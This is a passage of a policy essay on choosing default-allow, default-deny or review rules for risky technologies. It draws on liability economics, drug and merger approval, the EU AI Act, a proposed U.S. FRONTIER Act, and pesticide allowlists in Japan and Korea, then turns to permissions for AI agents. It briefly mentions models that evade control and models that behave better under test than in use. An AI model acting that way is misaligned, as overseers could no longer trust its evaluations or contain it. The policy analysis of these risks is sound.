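| Condition | Faulty business chatbot | Model that aids a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | The shop knows its own refund policy and sees the complaints | The developer knows the model, but governments may know more about weapons and attackers |
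| Can the company pay? | Usually, because each loss is small | Not in the worst cases |
| Is a lawsuit likely? | The customer can keep the chat, but many losses are too small to sue over | Survivors have every reason to sue, but must show that the model made a difference |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability, because a reviewer would have to check a huge number of chatbots | Possibly regulation, because there are few frontier models |

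To illustrate the second and third conditions with invented numbers, suppose the shop can spend $40,000 on a fix that spares its customers $100,000 of expected losses. If every injured customer sues and wins, the fix saves the shop $100,000, so the shop pays for it. If only a quarter of them do, the fix saves the shop $25,000, so it doesn't. Shavell's remedy is for courts to multiply the award by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of having to pay. Here they would multiply it by four, which would again make the fix worth paying for.

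Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its model could help with an attack that does $100 billion of harm. For $40 million, the developer can lower the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to society. But it can't lose more than the $10 billion it has (economists call such a company judgment-proof), so the precaution saves it at most $10 million in expected damages. Liability alone gives it no reason to spend the $40 million, and raising the damages makes no difference because it couldn't pay them.

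Some chatbots also fail the conditions. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, and that to sue them, users would need the legal help they lack. Sharma (2025) writes in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath* that plaintiffs have generally had little success against technology companies.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, and *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law would have to make companies buy it, because a company has no reason to insure against losses it could never pay. The company would then need permission again, from an insurer instead of an official. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as its precedent for AI, and American reactors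 need a licence as well as insurance.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both liability and safety regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough and companies don't always pay for the harm they cause.

### Harm that nobody can undo

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Thierer accepts this and allows for precaution when a technology threatens harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic". His table of suitable cases adds "highly probable" and lists improbable or distant harms among those that generally don't justify precaution. An AI-assisted attack would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it might also be unlikely and years away, so it meets some of the table's criteria for precaution and some of those against.

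A low probability of disaster isn't enough by itself to justify permitting something, since in the example above it was worth $40 million to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance. But if the imagined disaster is large enough, the same arithmetic will justify almost any delay. Thierer replies that a society that plans around every worst case never gets the best outcomes. Delay can also be dangerous, because attackers may find holes in software while a model that could help people find and repair them awaits approval.

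The way a developer releases a model also affects how much can go wrong before anyone corrects it. A company can switch off a model the same day a problem is found if it runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), argues that losing control of a finished system makes its harm harder to limit but doesn't make its development harder to regulate beforehand.

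Castro answers that other countries will release powerful models anyway, so American rules would mostly hold back American companies. This objection is serious if the foreign models are equally capable, but if they are some months behind, holding back American models still gives defenders those months to prepare.

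## The case for choosing the default by risk

Supporters of a third position would choose the default by risk instead of using one default for everything. They would forbid unlisted items where a mistake could be disastrous, permit them where a mistake would do little harm, and require a review where neither default is good enough. A developer could then let a coding agent read any file without asking but make it get permission before deleting a database.

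### Comparing the costs

Suppose an item turns up that no list mentions. It is harmful with probability *p*. If it is harmful, it does harm *H*, and if it isn't, it is worth *V* to the people who use it. Permitting such items costs *pH* on average. Forbidding them loses the value of the harmless ones, (1 − *p*)*V*. Forbidding is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which is the same as

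*p* > *V* / (*V* + *H*)

If an item's possible harm equals its possible value, a ban makes sense only when the item is more likely to be harmful than harmless. If the harm is 200 times the value, a ban makes sense once the chance of harm passes about 0.5%, so a government would be right to block 99 harmless items to stop one harmful one.

A review costs

*c* + *d*(1 − *p*)*V* + *mpH*

where *c* is the cost of the review itself, *d* is the share of a harmless item's value that its users lose while they wait, and *m* is the share of harmful items that the reviewer misses. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.01, *V* = 5, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.1 throughout.

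| Harm and delay | Permit | Forbid | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 1,000, *d* = 0.2 | 10 | 4.95 | 2.99 | Review |
| *H* = 100, *d* = 0.2 | 1 | 4.95 | 2.09 | Permit |
| *H* = 1,000, *d* = 0.8 | 10 | 4.95 | 5.96 | Forbid |

With *d* at 0.2, permitting has the lowest expected loss until the harm *H* reaches about 221, review has the lowest from there to about 2,960, and forbidding has the lowest above that. All these items have the same 1% chance of being harmful, so the best choice among them depends only on the size of the harm. With *d* at 0.8, a level that long queues can produce, review is never the best choice, however large the harm, because the fee and the delay alone cause a slightly larger loss than a ban.

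A bad reviewer can also make review pointless. In the first row of the table, review is no better than a ban once the reviewer misses about 30% of harmful items. Anthropic's paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, the loss from review would be about 10.6, worse than permitting everything. The classifier missed 11%, which would bring the loss to 3.09.

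Ranum and Thierer could both accept this formula and still disagree about most cases, because they would estimate its terms differently. Ranum thought attacks were common and needed only 30 programs, so for him *p* was high and *V* was low. Thierer thinks people underestimate *V*, since nobody knows in advance what an invention will be good for. The formula would narrow their disagreement to these estimates but wouldn't resolve it.

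The formula also ignores the possibility that a reviewer may refuse harmless items as well as delay them. It treats *p* as fixed, but the rule can change *p* because a company that must pass a review has a reason to submit safer products. It also treats the decision as final, even though people can learn from how the item is used.

### Screening plants in Australia

Australia checks new plant species before anyone may import them. Officials answer a set of questions about each plant, such as whether it has become a weed elsewhere, and then accept it, reject it or study it further. Few imported species become invasive, so even an accurate screen turns away many harmless plants for each invader it stops.

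Suppose importers propose 1,000 plant species, of which 20 would become invasive. A screen that correctly classifies 90% of both invasive and harmless species would stop 18 of the 20, but it would also reject 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the screen is worth having only if keeping out one invasive species is worth more than admitting five or six harmless ones.

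Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, applied this kind of test to Australia's real programme, weighing the trade that importers lose against the damage that the country avoids over periods from 10 to 500 years. They estimated a net benefit across the range of assumptions they thought reasonable, even though they chose low figures for the damage and high figures for the value of ornamental plants.

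The result depends on two features of plants. People rarely eradicate an invasive species, so the damage continues for decades. And a gardener who can't buy one shrub can usually buy another, so wrongly blocking a plant does little harm. Officials also have a long record of which plants became weeds and where. Reviewers of new AI models have no comparable record, so estimates of *p* and *m* for AI are much less reliable.

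### Learning after release

Some activities have side effects that nobody can learn about until the activity begins, by which time stopping it is costly. Competition authorities face this problem with mergers, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study it in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*.

Suppose the item with *H* = 1,000 in the earlier example would stay in use for ten years and do its harm evenly, at 100 a year. If the first year of use reveals the harm and the government then withdraws the item, the expected loss from permitting it is only 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 2.99 for review. But if withdrawal has a 50% chance of failing, the expected loss from permitting rises to 0.01 × (100 + 0.5 × 900) = 5.5, which is more than the 4.95 for a ban. The case for permitting an item on trial therefore depends heavily on whether the government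 can withdraw it.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, build a fuller model of this. A planner starts with some belief *q* that a product is good. Before release, the planner can pay for tests, and each result moves *q* up or down. After release, information keeps arriving at no direct cost, but the public suffers if the product is bad. The best policy has three cut-offs:

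- reject the product if *q* falls to *s*\*
- release it if *q* rises to *S*\*
- withdraw it after release if *q* falls to *z*\*, which lies between the other two

Suppose the cut-offs are 0.3 for rejection, 0.5 for withdrawal and 0.8 for release (again invented). If *q* is 0.6, an unreleased product needs more testing, while one already on sale should stay there. Regulators who treat old products more leniently than new ones may therefore be acting sensibly, at least if they keep monitoring the old ones. But part of the gap between the withdrawal and release cut-offs comes from the model's assumption that the planner can't take a product off sale, test it further and then bring it back.

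In the model, a company facing neither regulation nor liability would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If none does, making the company pay for all the harm is enough. If a little does, the regulator should control release and withdrawal, with some liability to discourage the company from testing weak products for too long in the hope of a lucky result. If a lot does, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability would make the company give up too early, so the regulator should remove liability and set easier standards for approval and for staying on the market.

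Henry and colleagues think this roughly fits existing practice, with ordinary products controlled mainly by liability and drugs mainly by approval. They place aircraft in between, with lenient certification backed by the threat of large lawsuits. Lenient certification can go badly wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they note went through less than two years of tests.

A frontier AI system probably brings large benefits to people other than its developer, which would favour lenient approval and little liability under this model of regulation. But the main version of the model also assumes that the regulator sees every test result and that the harm ends when the product is withdrawn. Developers don't publish all their tests, and no regulator can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

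### Starting where mistakes are cheap

A government can also let people use a new technology in some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out when that is best. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back to the old one. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a later disaster is larger.

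Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains now by switching, where *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The current risk of a disaster is *μλ*, where *μ* is the belief that one is coming at all and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive. The chance of being unable to switch back is *η*. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology, which rises with *δ*, the damage that technology does in the sector. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

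Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming, *μ*. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8%. The sectors with the least to lose adopt the technology first, and the others follow. For the slower-growing version of the technology, the equation implies that about 3% of sectors should be using it after 20 years, 29% after 30, and all of them after about 40.

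If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years in the example. This is because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only in sectors where the possible damage is larger than what the technology produces. Where it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

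These periods depend on rough inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that people might learn from early use, in which case trying AI in a few sectors sooner could be worthwhile. The order in which sectors adopt is therefore more useful than the dates.

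Companies won't necessarily follow that order by themselves, because they consider their own losses rather than everyone's. AI that spreads disinformation could be terrible for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt it. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption by all companies but wouldn't change which ones adopted first.

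Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a "regulatory sandbox". Companies may use the technology freely in sectors where the possible damage is below some limit, but may not use it in other sectors until a set date. This is default-allow for part of the economy and a temporary default-deny for the rest. They prove that, in their model, some version of this policy always improves on no regulation when companies bear only part of the damage. But the government has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, and general-purpose models make that harder because companies may use the same model to write advertisements and to run a power grid.

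### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

A risk-based rule needs a reviewer for the dangerous cases, and proposals for AI often take the FDA as their example. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes what drug approval relies on. A drug is a particular molecule, and its maker is easy to find. Doctors already know most of the ways a drug can hurt someone, and they can measure liver damage in large trials. Regulators know when a trial takes place. Insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs, which makes an illegal market harder to run.

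Frontier AI lacks several of these supports. Other companies can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, and either change can alter its risks. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use. Because of these problems, *m* in the formula could be large, and its size is unknown.

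Approval before release may also come too late. A failed drug is unlikely to hurt anyone in storage, but a thief could steal an unreleased model and run it. A regulator worried about theft would have to control training and storage as well as release. Developers abroad could avoid the process, and harm from their models might cross borders more easily than a bad medicine does.

Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nobody oversees AI developers on that scale.

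Requiring approval gives companies a reason to test their products. It also gives a drug company a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because the company expects to return with its next product. The cost formula does not include this advantage, which might be greater with AI developers because they release models far more often than drug companies release drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and required review before sale only in the 1930s. Governments could start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell also raise the objection that the worst risks may leave no one able to learn.

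### The European Union's lists

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly in unrelated matters as a result. A second list covers high-risk uses. Acemoglu and Lensman give critical infrastructure, worker management and law enforcement as examples from the original proposal. Developers must assess systems for these uses against standards before selling them. Most other uses are legal without this assessment, though some carry a duty to inform people, and general-purpose models have their own rules.

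The EU's AI Act permits unlisted uses by default, so the EU has to notice a harmful use before it can ban it, which can take years. The Act became law in 2024, but the EU did not ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make a picture of a clothed person look naked, until it amended the Act in July 2026. The ban began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other laws already prohibited some of this material before the amendment.

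The cost formula makes this an easy case. These apps are mostly for making such images of people without their consent, so *p* is close to 1 and *V* is close to 0. A ban makes sense even without an exact figure for the harm. Software for choosing job applicants is much harder to judge, because the same program could be fairer than a tired manager in one company and discriminate in another. That is a reason to classify it as high-risk rather than ban it.

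However, the Act for now treats a high-risk system much like an unlisted one. The amendment that banned the apps also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines risk control as acceptable when it is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers against this standard and recommend corrections, and the developers would have to report what they were doing in response. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion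 of damage, in one incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as through help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control.

The sponsors of the Obernolte-Franklin bill emphasised that its duties rise with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
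|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which must report at least every six months |

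The government would license the verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if models that the verifier had passed proved too dangerous. That would give verifiers a reason to keep *m* low. But injured people could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be its main risk.

Officials would have to review the computing threshold every two years, but they could only raise it. That would let them exempt harmless models if the law covered too many, but they would have to go back to Congress to cover smaller models that better training methods had made just as dangerous.

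A developer could release a model without waiting for approval, so the default is still to permit. But the Secretary of Commerce would have an emergency power to suspend a model, or restrict who may use it and for what, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the developer's internal use as well as public release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

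This works like a denylist whose entries expire, whereas a food ban stays in place until somebody removes it. The expiry dates limit how long a wrongful block can last, but they also require the government to keep proving its case against a model that may be just as dangerous on day 91. The order would bind the developer and those working with it, so it would do little about strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

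The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would partly address Castro's worry about officials delaying a company's releases for political reasons, though they could still act on other grounds.

None of this was law by mid-September 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill took its text from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July, with no later action. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules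 on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

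## The cost of listing what is permitted: food and chemicals

Ranum needed to list only 30 programs. A government that permits additives or pesticides by name has to decide about hundreds of substances in hundreds of foods, and update the list as farmers and manufacturers change what they use. Several governments have done this, and their records give a fair idea of how large the burden of listing is and who bears it.

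### What one entry contains

Entries on the European Union's additive list can be precise. Aspartame (E 951), for example, may be added to flavoured drinks at up to 600 milligrams per litre, but only if the drink has no added sugar or a reduced energy content. A manufacturer can quickly check a recipe against this limit, and an inspector can measure the aspartame in a bottle. Some entries use the term *quantum satis* instead of a number, which allows as much as the purpose requires and no more. These entries are harder to enforce because the manufacturer helps decide how much is enough.

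American applications contain similar information. Berg explains in *Food Safety and Synthetic Chemicals* that a company seeking FDA permission for an additive must state the additive's intended use, its effect and the quantity needed to produce that effect. Many other ingredients are exempt because they are generally recognised as safe, but this exemption doesn't cover colourings, so every colouring needs the agency's approval.

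The European category "flavoured drinks" includes cola, lemonade and any new flavoured drink, so regulators have to list the additives but not each product.

### From bacon to processed meat

Hong Kong also used to list individual products. Its old rules allowed 12 preservatives in 91 named foods and 7 antioxidants in another 8, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Preservatives in Food (Amendment) Regulation 2008* (2008). The amendment replaced the separate entries for bacon and ham with the category "processed meat", so a new kind of cured sausage no longer needed a change in the law.

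Hong Kong took its categories, and most of its permitted levels, from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization set up in 1963 to write food standards. It added a category for foods that fitted none of the Codex ones, such as gelatine. Under a further rule for mixtures, a pizza with ham on it may contain the ham's preservative, in proportion to the amount of ham, so pizza didn't need its own entry.

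The categories saved work on each food, but the new schedule still runs to nearly fifty pages, partly because officials also added 11 preservatives and antioxidants and let companies use them in more foods. Categories also admit foods that nobody has looked at individually, but that is tolerable here because the maximum level still applies to each one. Borrowing from Codex also gave Hong Kong a reason to remove the preservative propyl para-hydroxybenzoate, after a Codex committee found signs that it was toxic.

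### Japan's limits and the rule for everything else

Pesticides take more work to list than additives, because farmers use many of them on many crops and traces remain in the food. Until May 2006, Japan had about 10,000 residue limits, covering 250 pesticides and 33 veterinary drugs and feed additives on about 130 foods (Hamamoto 2006, *Summary of Japan's New Positive List System for Regulation of Agricultural Chemical*). A crop containing a pesticide for which no limit had been set was legal to sell unless officials thought it a health hazard. In 2003 the legislature reversed that default and gave the health ministry three years to prepare.

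The ministry set provisional limits for 758 chemicals in that time, and the number of substances with limits rose from 283 to 799, according to Yamada (2013). It could not have studied so many chemicals itself, so it used existing limits. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Introduction of the Positive List System for Agricultural Chemical Residues in Foods* (2005) lists the sources as Codex standards, limits from Japan's own pesticide registrations, and the limits of the United States, the EU, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, which the ministry assumed were based on toxicity studies of good enough quality. The ministry exempted 65 substances, including vitamin C, iron and neem oil. It also named 15 that must not be detectable in any food, such as the antibiotic chloramphenicol.

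For every other combination of chemical and food, the limit is 0.01 parts per million, or 10 micrograms per kilogram. The ministry started from a daily intake of 1.5 micrograms, a threshold that draws on earlier expert evaluations of flavourings, packaging chemicals and pesticides. Someone would reach that intake by eating 150 grams a day of food that contained the chemical at the limit. The ministry checked the limit against what Japanese people eat, and noted that the EU had just chosen the same one.

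Unlike a complete ban, this fallback allows traces that drift over from a neighbour's field, on the theory that almost any pesticide is harmless at that dose. Officials made exceptions where the theory seemed doubtful. Hamamoto lists 47 chemicals that already had a limit below 0.01 for some foods, and for these the lowest existing limit became the fallback. For 95 others, the test methods couldn't detect as little as 0.01, so the limit is the smallest detectable amount.

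Other rules saved the ministry from writing entries for processed food. For example, if a juice is concentrated eight times, its limit is eight times the limit for the fruit. Some pesticide ingredients also occur naturally in food. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Establishment of Applicable Laws and Ordinances in Response to the Implementation of* (2005) calls it "impossible to fully list" these substances and leaves them to case-by-case judgement, which is another example of "ask", this time within an allowlist.

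A properly researched entry takes much longer than a borrowed one. Akiyama, Iwasaki and Ito (2024), in *Basic Principles for Setting MRLs for Pesticides in Food Commodities in Japan*, describe the current method. Where Codex has a limit, Japan normally adopts it. Otherwise the experts need field trials in which growers use the pesticide as heavily, and as close to harvest, as its label will allow. A major crop such as rice normally needs at least six trials. The draft limit is then the largest of three numbers:

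- the highest residue in any trial
- the mean residue plus four standard deviations
- three times the mean, multiplied by a correction factor

Suppose four trials find residues of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, and the correction factor is 1. The three candidates are 0.3, about 0.53 and 0.6, so the draft limit is 0.6. The experts then add up how much of the pesticide people would eat across all the foods it may be on, with separate totals for small children, pregnant women and older people. They check that each total is within the acceptable daily intake.

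Japan's food safety commission planned to review the provisional limits for about 150 chemicals a year and finish in five years. But in February 2023, almost 17 years after the system began, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2023) was still revising some of them. The Consumer Affairs Agency (2026) has since taken over the job and was proposing new and changed limits in April 2026. Borrowing the limits allowed Japan to start on time but postponed much of the checking.

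Some of the work also fell to foreign companies. The ministry said it couldn't keep track of every chemical that other countries approve, so it published a guide for foreign companies that wanted to apply for a limit.

### Turmeric, coffee and other small crops

South Korea adopted the same fallback of 0.01 parts per million, for nuts, seeds and tropical fruit at the end of 2016 and for all crops on 1 January 2019. Previously, if a pesticide had no Korean limit for a crop, inspectors used the Codex limit, the limit for a similar crop, or the lowest limit set for that pesticide. According to *농약 허용물질목록 관리제도 바로 알기*, a leaflet from Korea's Rural Development Administration, the limit for one pesticide on soybeans would fall from 20 parts per million to 0.01. The limit for yuzu, a citrus fruit previously held to the mandarin limit, would fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

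Korea had about 7,000 limits in 2015. Chilli peppers had 210 of them and rice had 190, but leafy vegetables and other small crops had few. When officials applied the new rule to that year's 65,957 inspections, the failure rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0%.

*농약 허용물질목록관리제도* (2019), a set of slides from Korea's food ministry, compares failure rates in the first eight months of 2018 and 2019. The overall rate fell from 1.2% to 1.0%, although the rate for imports rose from 0.7% to 1.0%. Farmers may have become more careful about what they sprayed. The low failure rate is also partly a result of the government permitting more, since it had been adding limits very fast and had 12,961 by October 2019.

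About 3,500 of those limits were provisional and would lapse at the end of 2021 unless permanent ones replaced them. Some replacements were very different. For the insecticide cyfluthrin on kale, the ministry proposed to cut the limit from 2 milligrams per kilogram, a figure it had taken from abroad before 2000, to 0.05. For the fungicide chlorothalonil on sorghum, it raised the limit from 0.05 to 10. A 200-fold correction suggests that entries written in a hurry are rough. These changes don't prove that the old figures were dangerous or absurd, because a residue limit reflects how farmers use a pesticide as well as how toxic it is.

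Crops grown on little land were the main difficulty. 경기도농업기술원's *PLS 대응 주요 작물 농약직권 등록 시험* (2020), a research plan from Gyeonggi Province's agricultural institute, explains that pesticide makers avoid registering products for crops grown on less than 1,000 hectares because they would sell too little to justify the cost. This mattered more under default-deny than under default-allow, because farmers may have no legal way to deal with a pest if nobody has paid to register a pesticide for their crop.

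The state therefore pays for testing. The Gyeonggi institute planned to test 60 pesticides in 2020 on crops such as aubergines, with a budget of 180 million won, or about 3 million won (roughly $2,500) per pesticide. That pays only for testing whether the pesticide works and whether it damages the plant, and residue studies cost extra. The national government also cut the required testing for small-area crops from two years to one, and let results from one crop count for others in its group. Between 2019 and 2021, the state's herbicide tests alone covered 39 crops, according to *Current Status of Herbicide Ex officio Registration Test for Small-Area Cultivated Crops* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022).

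By early 2022, 689 provisional registrations had expired, and officials had arranged alternatives for 668 of them (Kim 2022, *National Agricultural Products Quality Management Service Strengthens Residual Pesticide Testing on Agricultural*). The crops still without alternatives included turmeric and coffee.

The fallback limit still catches a lot of produce. Song, Kim and colleagues studied 28,693 inspection records from 2018 to 2020 in *Comparative Analysis of Pesticide Residues in Agricultural Products in Circulation in Gyeonggi-do*. In the two years after the change, 121 of the 229 failures were under the 0.01 rule. Some of these came from accidental contamination and at least one from a smuggled pesticide, but others came from farmers using familiar products on crops they weren't registered for. Nobody knows how many were wrongful blocks, but some probably were, since a residue can be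 legal on one crop and illegal on a close relative just because nobody has paid for trials on the second crop.

Exporters had the same problem. Banana growers complained that the 0.01 rule would apply to many chemicals commonly used on bananas, and Korea responded by expanding the procedure for requesting limits for imports (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Institutional Integration and Risk-Based Food Safety Governance in South Korea*).

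### Mostly empty grids

Multiplying the number of chemicals by the number of foods gives the number of pairs that could have their own limit, and the fallback limit applies to the pairs that don't. This calculation counts each specific limit as covering one pair, but some Korean limits cover a whole group of crops, so the true coverage of specific limits is somewhat higher than it looks. The crop figures in the Korean rows are from 2015.

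| List | Chemicals | Foods or crops | Cells in the grid | Limits written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2005 | 283 | about 130 | about 37,000 | about 10,000 |
| Korea, 2015 | about 460 | over 200 | over 92,000 | about 7,000 |
| Korea, 2019 | 501 | over 200 | over 100,000 | 12,961 |

Even after its burst of work, Korea had set limits for only about one in eight combinations of pesticide and food. The EU has even more combinations to cover. It has more than 1,300 pesticides and 378 foods, according to *Global Regulatory Mandates as Drivers for Advanced Chemical Analysis in Food Safety*, which would make about 490,000 combinations. No regulator could run field trials for all of them, and most trials would be pointless because farmers don't use most pesticides on most crops.

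Inspectors also have to test for more substances once unlisted ones become illegal. Korea's standard laboratory test expanded from 370 pesticides to 473 in July 2019. This testing is part of the cost of an allowlist, in addition to the cost of writing it.

### Plastics that touch food

A different problem with Japan's list for food packaging was that the companies that had to obey it often didn't know what was in their materials. A company that sells lunch boxes, for example, may not know which additives are in the plastic it buys. Under the scheme from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, makers of raw materials therefore tell container makers, on request, whether a material complies, and container makers pass this on to their customers.

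The government could build on lists that industry associations already kept. *A Summary Report of FSCJ Workshop “Future Challenges and Opportunities in Developing* notes that those lists were voluntary and that companies outside the associations didn't have to follow them. The new list covers only synthetic resins. It took effect in June 2020, but companies could keep using materials already on the market until the end of May 2025. Five years is a long transition for a list that built on existing ones, which suggests that finding out what people already use can take as long as deciding what to allow.

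### No data, no market

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, covers far more substances than any of these lists because companies write the entries. Since 2007 its principle has been "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit a dossier on its properties and uses. Larger quantities require more tests, and companies that sell the same substance are supposed to share their data. The law covers old substances as well as new ones, whereas the United States let chemicals already in use in the 1970s stay on sale without review.

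The agency checks that a dossier is complete and issues a number, without having to judge the substance safe first. REACH is therefore default-deny when a substance's paperwork is missing, but fairly close to default-allow on safety. The EU keeps separate lists of the substances it restricts.

At the start, nobody knew how many substances there were. Officials had expected about 30,000, but in 2008 companies gave preliminary notice of about 143,000, many of them probably just in case. By the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500. The European Commission had forecast in 2003 that testing and registration would cost the chemicals industry €2.3 billion over eleven years. That comes to a little over €100,000 for each substance registered.

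Most of the dossiers that the agency examined closely lacked important safety information, although it tended to pick ones that looked weak. The law originally required it to check only 5% of dossiers, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. The list could cover 21,500 substances because companies wrote it, but many entries show only that a company submitted a file.

### Which AI actions are like aspartame

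Food regulators had several advantages. Aspartame is the same substance in every factory, so one entry works for everybody, and an inspector can measure how much of it is in a drink. New additives and pesticides arrive slowly enough for a committee to deal with them. Even Korea's rush in October 2019 added or changed only about 400 limits in one notice. Governments could copy most of their first lists from one another. Pesticide regulators could permit unlisted chemicals at a dose so small that they didn't need to know much about them.

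Some of what AI agents do is similar. Suppose a shop gives an agent a tool that issues refunds. The tool does the same thing each time, and software can check the amount, so "refunds of up to $50 on orders from the last 30 days" is an entry much like the one for aspartame. The shop adds new tools only occasionally. It would also need a limit on the daily total, because a thousand refunds of $50 would cost it $50,000. Japan's experts similarly add up a pesticide across the whole diet. Someone still has to write the policy, and a shop can't copy all of it from another shop with different accounts and customers.

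Something like the 0.01 rule can also apply to agents. An unlisted command could run on a disposable copy of the files, with no internet connection and no access to money. Most commands can do little harm there, and the agent can still get some work done. I think this is the most useful idea from the pesticide lists, because it avoids having to either refuse every unlisted command or ask a tired person about it. It doesn't help with actions that must affect the outside world to be useful, such as sending an email.

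Other actions lack a stable identity. An entry that permits an agent to run Python permits any program the agent writes in Python, which is a bit like listing "white powder" as an approved additive. An entry that lets the agent open any web page has the same problem, because the page's owner can change it after the check.

A general model's capabilities fit the food pattern worst. Nobody could list all the harmless questions, and there is usually no dose to measure, because one correct answer to a dangerous question may be enough to cause harm. Categories would shorten the list, as they did in Hong Kong. But a category like "processed meat" works because a maximum level applies to everything in it, and "chemistry questions" has no equivalent limit.

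An allowlist would probably do the most harm to unusual uses. Korea could pay for pesticide tests on turmeric because it knew that people were growing turmeric. The developer of a general model often doesn't know what its more unusual users do with the model until it refuses their requests.

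## Allowlists for the actions of AI agents

An agent's tools are much easier to list than a country's pesticides. A developer can usually name them all in a few minutes. But the same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on how the agent uses it, and which uses are acceptable changes from one task to the next.

### How Claude Code decides a call

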